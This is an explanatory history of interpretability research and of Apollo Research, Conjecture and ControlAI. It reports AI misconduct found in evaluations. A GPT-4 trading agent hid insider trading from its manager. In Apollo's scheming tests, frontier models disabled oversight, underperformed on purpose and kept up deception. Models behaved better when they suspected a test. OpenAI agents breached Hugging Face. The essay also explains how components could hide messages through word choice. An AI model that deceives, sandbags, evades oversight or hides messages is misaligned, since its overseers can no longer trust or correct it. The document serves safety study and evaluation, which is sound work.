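The acknowledgements suggest close contact between the groups. Trenton Bricken, the Anthropic paper's first author, was the first at Anthropic to build sparse autoencoders and argue for them. Conjecture's report acknowledges his comments, so he knew of it early, and by June 2023 he had replicated its main experiment. But the report cites a 2022 paper of his showing that another kind of autoencoder learns sparse features, so he may well have already been working toward the same method. Anthropic's paper also acknowledges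 Cunningham, Smith, Huben and Ewart.

The two teams ran separate experiments, so each paper partly replicates the other. But they did not choose the method independently, since both had read the same two sources, one from Anthropic and one from Conjecture. Sharkey estimated that his report had brought this line of research forward by 0.1 to 4 months. A reader of Huben's post concluded that so many teams were pursuing the same easy discoveries that slowing the research would require stopping all of them.

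### Larger models and automated explanations

Bricken and colleagues estimated how large an autoencoder a bigger model would need. With 100 features per number, a layer 10,000 numbers wide would need a million features. Each feature takes 10,000 parameters in the encoder and 10,000 in the decoder, so the autoencoder for one layer would have about 20 billion parameters. They thought it might end up costing more than the model, as Conjecture had feared, but that labs like theirs were good at this kind of engineering problem.

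In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and drew public attention with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Huben observed in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that the design had barely changed in eight months. He also warned against naming features after the examples that activate them most. Judging by eye from Anthropic's graph, he thought that under 10% of the bridge feature's activity was strong enough for the name to fit, and that it fired mostly on text unrelated to the bridge. No one had shown that the method could reliably find a concept that a researcher named in advance.

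OpenAI's study followed in June. Its lead author was Leo Gao, the EleutherAI founder who had gone there in 2022 and had given Cunningham's team feedback on their draft. Gao's team dropped the L1 penalty, which has an awkward side effect. Suppose that a single feature has a true strength of 2 and that α is 1. The autoencoder then minimises

(2 − c)² + c,

which is smallest at c = 1.5. In general the answer falls short by α ÷ 2. A reader worked out this example after Sharkey remarked that the penalty probably made autoencoders undershoot. Gao's team instead used an older technique called TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths for each activation and sets the rest to zero. Researchers can then choose the level of sparsity directly, and nothing pushes the surviving strengths down. The largest autoencoder had 16 million features and read the activations of GPT-4. When the team put its reconstructions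 in place of GPT-4's own activations, the model did about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing.

The method then came back to EleutherAI. Its open library for training sparse autoencoders, now called Sparsify, roughly follows the recipe of Gao's team. A second library, Delphi, explains features automatically. EleutherAI's researchers wanted to explain millions of features, and at that scale it was too expensive to have a model predict how strongly each feature fires on every token. In one of their cheaper tests, a language model gets an explanation and a batch of passages and picks out the passages where the feature fires. In another, some words are highlighted, and the model decides whether they are the ones that triggered the feature. These tests are less demanding, since an explanation can pass without predicting how strongly the feature fires.

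Researchers also moved between the groups. By August 2024 Cunningham had co-written a note on judging dictionary features, published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

### Different seeds, different features

Conjecture had reasoned that two good dictionaries would agree because there was only one correct set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI tested this on models of realistic size by training autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. On a feed-forward layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per dictionary, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Paulo and Belrose also found differences between seeds in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several autoencoder designs. TopK autoencoders,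 which Gao's team had promoted and EleutherAI had adopted, varied more between seeds than L1 autoencoders did, even at the same sparsity.

Bricken and colleagues had seemed to find the opposite in 2023. They trained two language models as well as two autoencoders from different seeds, and the median correlation between the activity of a feature in one autoencoder and that of its counterpart in the other was 0.72. Both results can be true, since Anthropic used the L1 version, a much smaller dictionary and a tiny language model, and a median of 0.72 allows for many poor matches. Anthropic had taken no position on whether models are really composed of features, but its researchers thought the agreement between models suggested that features had some existence of their own. The newer result weakens that argument for large dictionaries.

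Paulo and Belrose concluded that researchers should treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up a model's activations, and not expect a complete list of the features the model uses. Cunningham and colleagues had mentioned the ambitious goal of enumerative safety, in which researchers list and explain every feature of a model and so guarantee that it will not, for example, deceive people. But if another seed would produce a substantially different list, no single list can support such a guarantee.

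Also in January 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reported that autoencoders get broadly similar scores on the usual quality measures whether they are applied to a trained model or one with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words in its input, and each word appears in only a small part of the text. An autoencoder can therefore probably find a "legal terms" feature that comes from the input and get a good score for it. This means a high explanation score does not show that the model uses the feature in anything it has learned to do. Cunningham's experiments with copied and removed features are better evidence of such use, because they changed a trained model's output.

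In June 2026, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues published a partial defence, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with a new seed. Stable features contributed most to rebuilding activations and preserving the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and tended to fire rarely, on superficial patterns in the text.

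They also argued that the unstable features are not just noise. Suppose the model uses a whole plane of directions to represent something. One autoencoder might describe the plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The best match for the first direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6, and for the second 0.8, so the MMCS is only 0.7 even though both pairs span the same plane. In an artificial model where Gerasimov and colleagues knew the true structure, autoencoders reliably recovered such planes but divided them differently each time. Researchers could therefore trust groups of related features more than single ones, though they would first have to work out which features belong together.

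### Transcoders, probes and the present state of the method

An autoencoder describes what a layer contains at one moment and says nothing about how the next layer uses it. Sharkey had listed this gap among the method's unsolved problems. A transcoder addresses part of it. It has the same structure, but researchers train it to predict a feed-forward layer's output y from its input x:

y ≈ D · ReLU(Ex + b), with loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + a sparsity term.

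Here ŷ is the transcoder's prediction, E is the encoder's matrix and D is the decoder's. Each feature links a pattern in the input to a contribution to the output, so researchers can trace a computation through the layer instead of only labelling its result. In early 2025, EleutherAI researchers, again including Paulo and Belrose, compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders and found transcoder features significantly more interpretable. They also found that adding a linear path beside the sparse one reduced the error without making the features harder to interpret. Later that year, Anthropic used a version of the transcoder whose features can write to several later layers to trace the steps behind individual answers from its Claude models.

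Other researchers compared sparse autoencoders with probes, which are much simpler and learn one direction directly from labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance. In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which Neel Nanda led, reported that probes detected harmful requests better than autoencoder features did, and said it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. Nanda had replicated Anthropic's 2023 results and published two trained autoencoders for others to use.

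Sparse autoencoders also disappointed at steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to push its output towards a topic or style. On the AxBench benchmark, simple baselines steered better than sparse autoencoders, but according to the title of a paper written in reply, autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines". Tests in which the experimenter picks the concept beforehand suit methods that learn from labels, but they are also the tests that matter to a company that wants to block a known kind of request.

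The best remaining argument for sparse autoencoders is that they can find features researchers didn't know to look for. Nobody at Anthropic would have thought to train a probe for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Cywiński and colleagues used the method for this kind of search, although other methods also found their secret word. A dictionary that is incomplete and changes with the seed can still be useful here, because a researcher can test any promising feature separately by altering it and watching the model's output.

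Sharkey had already suspected that sparse autoencoders miss the features that matter most to the network's computation and split features too finely. At Apollo Research he turned from decomposing a model's activations to decomposing its parameters.

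## Apollo Research: founding, interpretability and evaluations, 2023 to 2026

Sharkey did his work on parameters at Apollo Research, a London organisation that he and Braun helped start in 2023 to test AI models for deception. *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023) listed eight starting members. Three of them, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, had co-written Conjecture's sparse autoencoder report. Millidge left Apollo almost immediately, on good terms, for another opportunity.

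The chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had a different background. His CV lists a doctorate in machine learning at Tübingen and a part-time fellowship at Epoch, a group that tracks trends in AI, and then Apollo from May 2023. According to the job advertisement *Apollo Research is hiring evals and interpretability*, Braun and Lucius Bushnaq led the interpretability work with guidance from Sharkey, while Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer led the evaluations with guidance from Hobbhahn. "Offshoot of Conjecture" is therefore a fair description of Apollo's interpretability side, which carried on Conjecture's work on superposition, but not of the evaluations, for which Apollo is now better known.

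### From a sponsored non-profit to a company

Hobbhahn and colleagues worried most about strategic deception, in which a misaligned model hides its misalignment from the people overseeing it. If developers could detect such deception, they could try an alignment method, check whether it had produced a deceptive model, and try again if it had. Without a way to detect deception, they might get only one attempt.

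Apollo planned to publish research that others could use and to audit frontier labs' models. It also wanted to advise lawmakers. By demonstrating dangerous behaviour in controlled settings, it hoped to make companies show that their models were safe, rather than leave safety researchers to show that they were dangerous. It promised that if its tools proved inadequate, it would say so widely and argue against developing potentially dangerous models.

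Apollo began with the charity Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor. Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated that they were $1.4 million short for the first year. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,535,480 in June 2023 (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*) and later added $2,178,700 (*Apollo Research General Support*). A donor who had mentored Hobbhahn wrote on Manifund that Apollo's agenda was close to their ideal for a new alignment organisation, but thought that Apollo might be growing too quickly (*Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*).

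Apollo Research's contract work in its first year included developing deception tests for the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI) and looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's fine-tuning service before its release. By December 2024 Apollo was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and starting with Amazon and Microsoft. Apollo Research (2024) nevertheless reported that it still lacked long-term philanthropic commitments and that its leaders spent a lot of their time raising money.

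In 2023 the founders left Apollo's legal form open, but said philanthropic or public money would be best because a business selling audits would face "obvious perverse incentives". In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its owners' returns. It argued that demand for its research and tests was growing too fast for a non-profit to meet (Apollo Research, 2026). The investment firm 50Y led the first funding round, and the new company bought the non-profit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer. A separate product team now builds software that monitors AI coding agents, and philanthropy still pays for some of the research.

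To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. The board currently has three seats, so he has a third of the votes, and two mission directors would have the same share on a board of six. Mission directors can argue for the mission with more authority than a minority usually has, but they can't win a vote on their own.

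### Training dictionaries on the model's output

For interpretability, the 2023 plan was to develop a new method and continue the work on superposition. The new method was presumably the one Bushnaq and colleagues published in 2024 as *The Local Interaction Basis*. It rewrites activations so that features in neighbouring layers interact as little as possible. It worked on small networks for arithmetic and image recognition but brought no substantial improvement on language models, and the researchers concluded that it was not yet usable there.

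The second bet did better. An ordinary sparse autoencoder may spend its features on whatever makes up most of an activation, including parts that the rest of the model ignores. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), Braun, Taylor and colleagues replaced the reconstruction error. They put the rebuilt activation back into the model, ran the later layers on it, and compared the new prediction, p̂, with the original one, p:

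loss = (KL divergence between p and p̂) + α(c₁ + c₂ + …).

The second term is the usual sparsity penalty.

Suppose an activation is (1, 10), and the later layers use only the first number, x₁, to choose between "yes" and "no". The probability of "yes" is σ(2x₁), or 88%. If the dictionary can keep only one feature, the two kinds of training favour different features.

| Feature kept | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Probability of "yes" |
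|---|---|---|---|
| Second number | (0, 10) | 1 | 50% |
| First number | (1, 0) | 100 | 88% |

Ordinary training prefers the first row because the squared error is smaller. End-to-end training prefers the second, since the model's prediction hasn't changed.

On the smallest GPT-2, the end-to-end dictionaries needed fewer than half as many active features as ordinary ones for the same loss of performance. They also needed fewer features in total and were no harder to interpret. But a dictionary trained only on the output can produce the right answer through computations in the later layers that the model would not normally use. Different random seeds also gave noticeably different dictionaries. Braun and colleagues therefore tried a third version, which also penalises differences between the original and altered activations in the later layers. It kept most of the gain and was much more stable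 across seeds.

This approach gives less reason than ordinary autoencoders do to suspect that a feature reflects the text rather than the model. It still doesn't explain how the model's parameters compute the feature.

### Splitting up the parameters

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues took up the parameters in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They write all the parameters of a network, θ, as a sum of components of the same size:

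θ = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

Many sums would do, so they train the components to meet three conditions. The components must add up to the original network. For any one input, a few of them must be enough to reproduce the network's output. And each must be simple, which in practice means that its matrices have low rank and so perform few separate operations. Written as a loss, with weights β and γ, this is

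‖θ − ΣP‖² + β‖f(x, θ) − f(x, active components)‖² + γ(complexity of the active components),

where f(x, θ) is the network's output for input x.

A matrix W that stores three features in two dimensions might have the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). It can be split by column into three components, each containing one column and zeros elsewhere, or by row into two components. In both cases, the components add up to W.

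| Input | Output of W | Column components needed | Row components needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Second feature only | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Third feature only | (−0.6, −0.8) | 1 | 2 |

The second condition therefore favours the columns, which are the three features the matrix stores. Singular value decomposition, which Millidge and Black had used at Conjecture, would have given at most two directions.

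The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on a given input, and keeps the most important ones. It recovered the known mechanisms in a toy model of superposition, and it largely separated a hundred small functions that a network computed with only fifty neurons, even when the network spread them over two layers. These tests are informative because researchers knew the right answer, which they rarely do when they decompose a network, but the networks were tiny. The method was also sensitive to its settings and needed a great deal of computation, since every component is as large as the network. Splitting the smallest Pythia model into 10,000 components this way would take 700 billion numbers.

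Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published a cheaper successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, in June 2025. Each component is now one column vector times one row vector in a single layer, which takes far less memory. A small extra network predicts the importance g, between 0 and 1, of every component for every input. During training the program multiplies each component by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 always stays whole. One with g = 0 may shrink to any size, and one with g = 0.4 keeps at least 40% of its strength. The network's output has to stay the same whatever the random numbers are, while a penalty pushes every g down. A component gets a low importance only if the network can really do without it.

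The new version needed less tuning, recovered the known mechanisms more accurately and worked on somewhat larger toy networks. They were still toy networks.

By then its three authors had moved to Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, and Apollo's original interpretability team had broken up. The line of work that began with Conjecture's report therefore left Apollo about two years after Conjecture's alumni helped to found it. Other Apollo staff continued a narrower kind of interpretability. In February 2025 Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, which comes close to the 2023 plan's aim of using behavioural tests and internal states together. With a threshold that raised a false alarm on 1% of ordinary chats, their probe caught 95 to 99% of a Llama model's deceptive answers. They still judged this insufficient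 as a robust defence, partly because a deployed model handles so many ordinary chats that a 1% rate would produce many false alarms.

### What the scheming tests measure

Apollo uses "scheming" to mean an AI covertly pursuing aims that its developers do not share. In a comment on the 2023 announcement, a reader asked whether Apollo would test models' ability to deceive when pushed or their inclination to do so. Hobbhahn answered that it would test both, in stages. Researchers would first look for the component skills of deception while giving the model plenty of help, then look for deception as a whole, then reduce the help, and finally study which training methods make deception more likely.

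In 2023 Apollo showed a GPT-4 agent in a simulated trading firm acting on inside information and then hiding this from its manager. In December 2024 Meinke, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. They tested six models in simulated tasks where the model's goal conflicted with the wishes of the people in charge, and looked for hidden actions such as disabling oversight or deliberately scoring badly. Five of the six schemed in at least one task. OpenAI's o1 was the most persistent and kept up its deception in over 85% of follow-up questions.

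These figures show what models could do in 2024 but are weak evidence of how often they would do it in ordinary use. The researchers designed the situations to bring out the behaviour, and in most of them told the model to pursue its goal strongly. Without that instruction, models still schemed sometimes, but less often. Tests like these require a model to act over many steps, which EleutherAI's evaluation harness was not built for. In November 2024 Apollo adopted Inspect, an open testing framework from the UK AISI.

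In a joint study in September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI tested whether training could reduce the behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) described scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. Because an agenda can't be observed, the researchers used covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, as a proxy. They trained models to read and reason about written principles against covert action before acting, then tested them on 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks.

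| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

That is roughly a thirtyfold reduction, though some serious failures remained. The result is complicated by the models sometimes writing in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed such remarks and rarer when they added them. The summary of a talk by Hobbhahn (2025) in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* gives rates of 1 to 2% for such awareness in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% in an experimental model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. These are different models, so the figures don't show a trend by themselves.

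If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, awareness could make the training look more effective than it was. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of situations when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. Researchers will measure a rate of 9.8% if it suspects 2% of the tests, 7.9% if it suspects 20.6%, and 1% if it suspects 90%, although its behaviour outside the tests is the same in each case. For awareness alone to reduce o3's rate from 13% to 0.4%, the trained model would have to recognise about 97% of the tests. Models have mentioned being tested far less often than that, so the training probably had some real effect. But a model may not write down everything that influences its answer, and the researchers said they could not rule out that awareness caused part of the reduction.

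### Objections to the tests

Some of the sharpest criticism came from the UK AISI, one of Apollo's partners. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues, compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, had no strong theory to test and read human traits into the animals' behaviour. The comparison is fair for demonstrations such as the trading agent, which prove that something can happen once. It is less fair for the 2025 study, which measured rates before and after a change and directly altered the suspected cause. Still, "covert action" is easier to count than scheming, and a model may quietly break a rule without having any aim of its own.

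An adviser to ControlAI, the campaign group whose founder had also worked at Conjecture, criticised AI evaluation as a whole in the essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*. The adviser pointed out that Apollo's published theory of change assumes laws that require outside audits and action on bad results. No such laws existed, the adviser wrote, and testing organisations were drawing effort away from passing them. The essay also argues that testing puts the burden of proof on the public, which must show that a model is dangerous before anyone stops it. Apollo had said in 2023 that it wanted this burden reversed.

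Readers replied that laws did exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that a legislature can impose audits more easily if competent auditors are already working. This seems right, but a company that has to give testers access still doesn't have to act on what they find, which was the adviser's second point.

The criticism of Apollo's independence is harder to answer. Companies decide whether, when and on what terms testers get access, and people in the field had told the adviser that they could lose that access by criticizing companies publicly. The essay adds that two of Apollo's co-founders had gone to Goodfire, which it describes as using interpretability to improve capabilities. One reader called that description unfair, and also thought it normal for people to move between regulators and industry wherever regulators need expertise. Apollo's change of legal form makes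 its independence a more pressing question, because it now has investors as well as partnerships with companies it tests.

Apollo has mostly agreed with its critics about the limits of the tests. Schoen of Apollo and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI wrote that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. In September 2026 Hobbhahn told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse, according to Apollo Research's summary of his testimony. The founders had promised to do roughly this if their methods fell short.

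### Inside OpenAI, late 2026

In May 2026, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* argued that tests based only on a model's replies are useful for a first assessment, but that evaluators looking for deception need deeper access. Four months later, Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* added that testing only the finished model comes too late, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. Some risks also depend on the company's own monitoring as much as on the model. Apollo's example was the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer, well before any release. It concluded that outside evaluators would have to work inside the company with access equivalent to an employee's.

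Evaluators could also look at confidential training records and publish only their conclusions, which would make a developer's claims more credible without revealing its methods. They could spread the cost of learning to do this over several developers, as Apollo Research argued, but only if such assessments became normal.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on 16 November 2026, names Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants. Apollo is therefore working alongside Goodfire, which hired Apollo's interpretability researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six will study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. The team will examine whether training rewards such subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens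 when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI agreed to provide code, training data, records of the models' reasoning and rewards, and intermediate checkpoints. It limited access to agreed questions, models and periods, and it chooses which employees the team may talk to, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms for publication. Under these terms, OpenAI may remove confidential information from the two planned reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

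Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and thezvi judged that the pilot fell well short of this. Balesni, who had helped start Apollo's evaluations and later worked at OpenAI, was also critical. In the week he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they were even discussing it, given Altman's promise.

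By early December, Apollo and OpenAI openly disagreed about the scope of the assignment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI treated it as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An OpenAI employee replied that this part was the entire training run of a frontier model, according to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026). Both statements may be accurate, since a full training run would still exclude the other models OpenAI uses internally. Researchers at the security group Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. If so, the agreement lets Apollo say that and explain which limits prevented one.

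## From Conjecture to ControlAI, 2023 to 2026

Sharkey and many of Conjecture's other interpretability researchers left in the months after the company stopped doing their kind of work. By 2023 Leahy doubted that interpretability research would make very capable AI safe, and in a talk at MIT that March he argued that by default the field would probably do more harm than good. Conjecture now planned to build AI systems so that there was less to decipher.

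### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, published on 25 February 2023, announced the company's main safety proposal. The goal was to "build predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". Developers of a boundable system can say beforehand what it will be unable to do. An AGI (artificial general intelligence) can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, and an aligned one would need the right aims because people could not supervise everything it did. Conjecture thought boundable systems would be far simpler to build than aligned AGIs and a useful step towards a full solution to alignment.

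In Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, "emulation" means that a system should reach its answers by steps like those a person would take, not that it should copy a brain or get good results for reasons nobody can follow. *Cognitive Emulation* uses "Magical" for the powerful systems that other companies train end to end, with a single training process shaping everything between the input and the output.

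A shop that wants to automate refunds could give a large model each customer's emails and let it decide on and issue the refunds. Or it could use one small model to find the date of purchase, ordinary code to compare that date with the shop's rules, and a second small model to judge whether a photograph shows damage. If the second system makes a bad decision, an engineer can find the step that failed. The second system also has clear limits, because a component that can only output a date cannot issue a refund.

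Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, a later page on the company's website, contrasts these two approaches on a larger scale. On the "risky" path, a company trains the most general model it can, adds software that lets the model act on its own, and gives it open access to tools. Conjecture proposed instead to train language models for specific tasks, use them sparingly as parts of a larger program, automate real workflows with the result, and then move on to harder ones.

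Conjecture withheld most of the technical details because other companies were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. But the idea itself implies that a working system would need very reliable steps, because errors accumulate. If a task takes n steps, each goes right with probability p, and one mistake spoils the result, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Steps in the task | 99% reliable steps | 99.9% reliable steps |
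|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

Visible steps help here because a program or a person can check each one. If the checks catch nine errors in ten and the system then gets the step right, accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%. But somebody has to design those checks, which is easy for a date and hard for a judgement such as whether an experiment is worth running.

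The developers would have to bound the whole system as well as its parts. A component that writes programs and one that runs them can together do things that neither could do alone. The number of combinations grows with the number of components, so developers can infer less and less about the system from the limits of each part.

Finally, the steps that people read would have to be the ones that produce the answer. A language model can write a sensible explanation for a decision it reached some other way, and EleutherAI's experiments with quirky models showed that a model's output can differ from its internal representations. An accurate note from one component to another could also contain a hidden message. Choosing between two synonyms at 20 places in a note is enough to encode over a million different messages. Nothing suggests that Conjecture's components did this, but its developers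 would have needed a way to rule it out.

### What Conjecture sold, and the first objections

The best-known product was Verbalize, a subscription speech-to-text service that Conjecture released in early 2023. Outsiders who looked at it that year found it easy to use but probably no more powerful than Whisper, OpenAI's free speech model, though nobody had compared the two in detail. They estimated that about a third of Conjecture's staff worked on products. Transcription suits the cognitive emulation approach, since a transcription program can do only one thing, but nobody needs that approach to build one.

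Conjecture later concentrated on automating office work, though in its published roadmap for "2025 and beyond" it still aimed to build software whose reasoning people could trace. It is not clear that the company ever moved from office work to the harder intellectual work that its safety argument required.

LessWrong readers raised the question of competitiveness almost as soon as *Cognitive Emulation* was posted. One said the announcement "massively reduces my expectation for Conjecture's future value". This reader argued that a small organisation is useful when others can combine its results with their own work, as they could with Conjecture's interpretability research. The reader thought cognitive emulation had no connection to what anyone else was building, so it would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Another reader liked the proposal because it was so different.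 Since nobody knew how to solve alignment, this reader thought unusual research that was not obviously bad seemed worth having, even if it was likely to fail.

The first reader was right about the industry. Companies kept training larger general models and giving them tools, because one general model can take on a new task without anyone designing the steps. Conjecture's method would have had to be much cheaper or more dependable for them to adopt it. It might still have suited a hospital or a bank that had to explain every decision, but serving those customers would not have changed how the frontier labs built AI.

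The proposal was also vague, and the secrecy made that worse. Several readers asked for a concrete research path or the strategic assumptions behind the plan, and months later Conjecture had not answered them. Its rules for dangerous information may have justified its silence if the missing details would have helped competitors, but they also left outsiders unable to tell whether Conjecture was withholding promising details or had not worked them out.

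### The anonymous critique of June 2023

In June 2023 two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI safety or fund it. They recommended most other AI safety organisations over Conjecture as places to work, and advised funders to withhold money until the company had dealt with the critics' concerns.

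The critics thought Conjecture's research was weak. They judged that even its combined output would fall short of the standard for a workshop paper, which is lower than that for a conference paper. In their view, the researchers did not state how confident they were, picked favourable examples and moved on without testing their ideas in other settings. The company had published nothing in a peer-reviewed venue. The critics were also sceptical of cognitive emulation, which they called "incredibly ambitious", though they admitted that they had little information about it.

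This part of the critique has held up only in part. Conjecture's own review in 2022 had been nearly as harsh, and the polytope lens has had little influence since. But the critics closely examined *Simulators*, the polytope lens and the rules on secrecy because Conjecture's leaders had been most excited about those. They mentioned only in passing the sparse autoencoder report, which proved far more influential.

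Their criticism of Leahy was more personal. In 2019, as a student, he had announced a copy of GPT-2 that turned out to be weaker than the smallest model in OpenAI's series. He later admitted that his measuring code was flawed and that he had mixed test data into the training data. The critics also reported complaints that he told investors Conjecture was very interested in products when its main concern was safety, and that the company had exaggerated its standing in the field to government officials. Their sources wanted confidentiality, so readers could not check these complaints and Conjecture had few specifics to respond to.

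The critics also blamed Leahy for part of the race to build more capable AI, because of his role in EleutherAI. Mostaque, who had hired much of Stability AI's first team from EleutherAI, said in February 2023 that "Eleuther basically split into two", with Stability working on capabilities and Conjecture on alignment. The critics thought Leahy had been too optimistic that a community drawn by access to powerful models would do much alignment research. They credited EleutherAI's models with making some valuable safety research possible, and they considered OpenAI and Anthropic far more responsible for the race.

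They also worried about Conjecture's corporate structure. It was an ordinary start-up in which the founders held most of the votes and venture capitalists owned about a third of the company. It had grown from nothing to at least 22 people in about a year and had largely failed to raise money from funders close to effective altruism. The critics feared that commercial pressure would push it into training ever larger models. They suggested that control pass to an independent board after a set trigger, such as the company reaching a certain valuation. Apollo's mission directors, introduced in 2026, are a much milder version of that idea.

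Conjecture's executives called the post a "hit piece". They agreed that the research had been weak and noted that they had said so themselves. They complained that the critics relied on outdated private discussions from August 2022 between Conjecture, about 15 grantmakers, and FTX's charitable fund. The critics replied that over 90% of the post came from public information and their own impressions. They made the tone more neutral and stated more clearly that Leahy had admitted his mistake over GPT-2, but they did not withdraw their main claims.

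Readers argued over whether it was fair to judge such a young company by its results. One said that Conjecture was pursuing "hits-based" research, in which most projects fail and a rare success makes up for the rest, so a poor early record proves little. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, replied that funders still need some reason to expect a hit, and that defenders should say what it is. The first reader came to think that public advice against working somewhere needs no more evidence than advice in favour of it.

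The executives' reply also included the policy that Leahy later left the company to pursue. They wrote that anyone who cared about stopping the race should push for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and oppose the companies trying to build it. They accused OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to build it by choice, not because investors had forced them to.

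### ControlAI, from a pause to a prohibition

Andrea Miotti worked on strategy and policy at Conjecture. He published transcripts in which Leahy and Alfour debated alignment with Shah and with Paul Christiano, and wrote recommendations for the Foundation Models Taskforce, a new British government body with £100 million to spend on AI safety. In 2023 he founded ControlAI as a separate non-profit.

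ControlAI's early campaigns addressed issues that governments were already discussing. Before Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, ControlAI and Leahy called on governments to pause AGI development. Leahy was invited to the summit and predicted that it would achieve little. The group then campaigned for laws against deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, audio or video made with AI. Leahy presented this as a starting point for people worried about extinction, since deepfakes had visible victims and a law against them would have established that companies are responsible for what their systems make possible.

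*A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti and others published in October 2024, set out a larger programme in three phases. Governments would first pass laws meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then create international institutions to keep rivalry between countries from undermining those laws. After that, researchers could develop powerful AI on scientific foundations that kept it under human control. The first phase included licences for developers and prohibitions on AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of the computers they run on. It also applied the principle of cognitive emulation to all developers by prohibiting "unbounded" systems, whose abilities nobody can reliably limit in advance.

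Conjecture and ControlAI shared people and ideas. *The Compendium*, an argument for stopping the race to AGI that appeared soon afterwards, was written by Leahy, Alfour, Chris Scammell and Shimi, who had all worked at Conjecture, and Miotti, who ran ControlAI after leaving Conjecture. Leahy also advised ControlAI while he was still running Conjecture.

In 2023 people in the AI safety community disputed whether ControlAI had disclosed these ties clearly enough. The ties mattered because Conjecture was selling an alternative to large general models, so it could have gained from laws that restricted them. The gain was probably small, since Conjecture was hardly a rival to OpenAI, and its leaders publicly made the same arguments for a pause as ControlAI. But an official who heard from both might have thought their opinions were independent.

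ControlAI's public demand became stricter over time, although its allies at Conjecture had wanted a ban since at least June 2023. In November 2025 ControlAI was still asking British lawmakers to support "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". By August 2026, its *Superintelligent AI* called for prohibiting anyone, anywhere from developing superintelligence, which it defined as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. It claimed that superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and that no method existed to control it.

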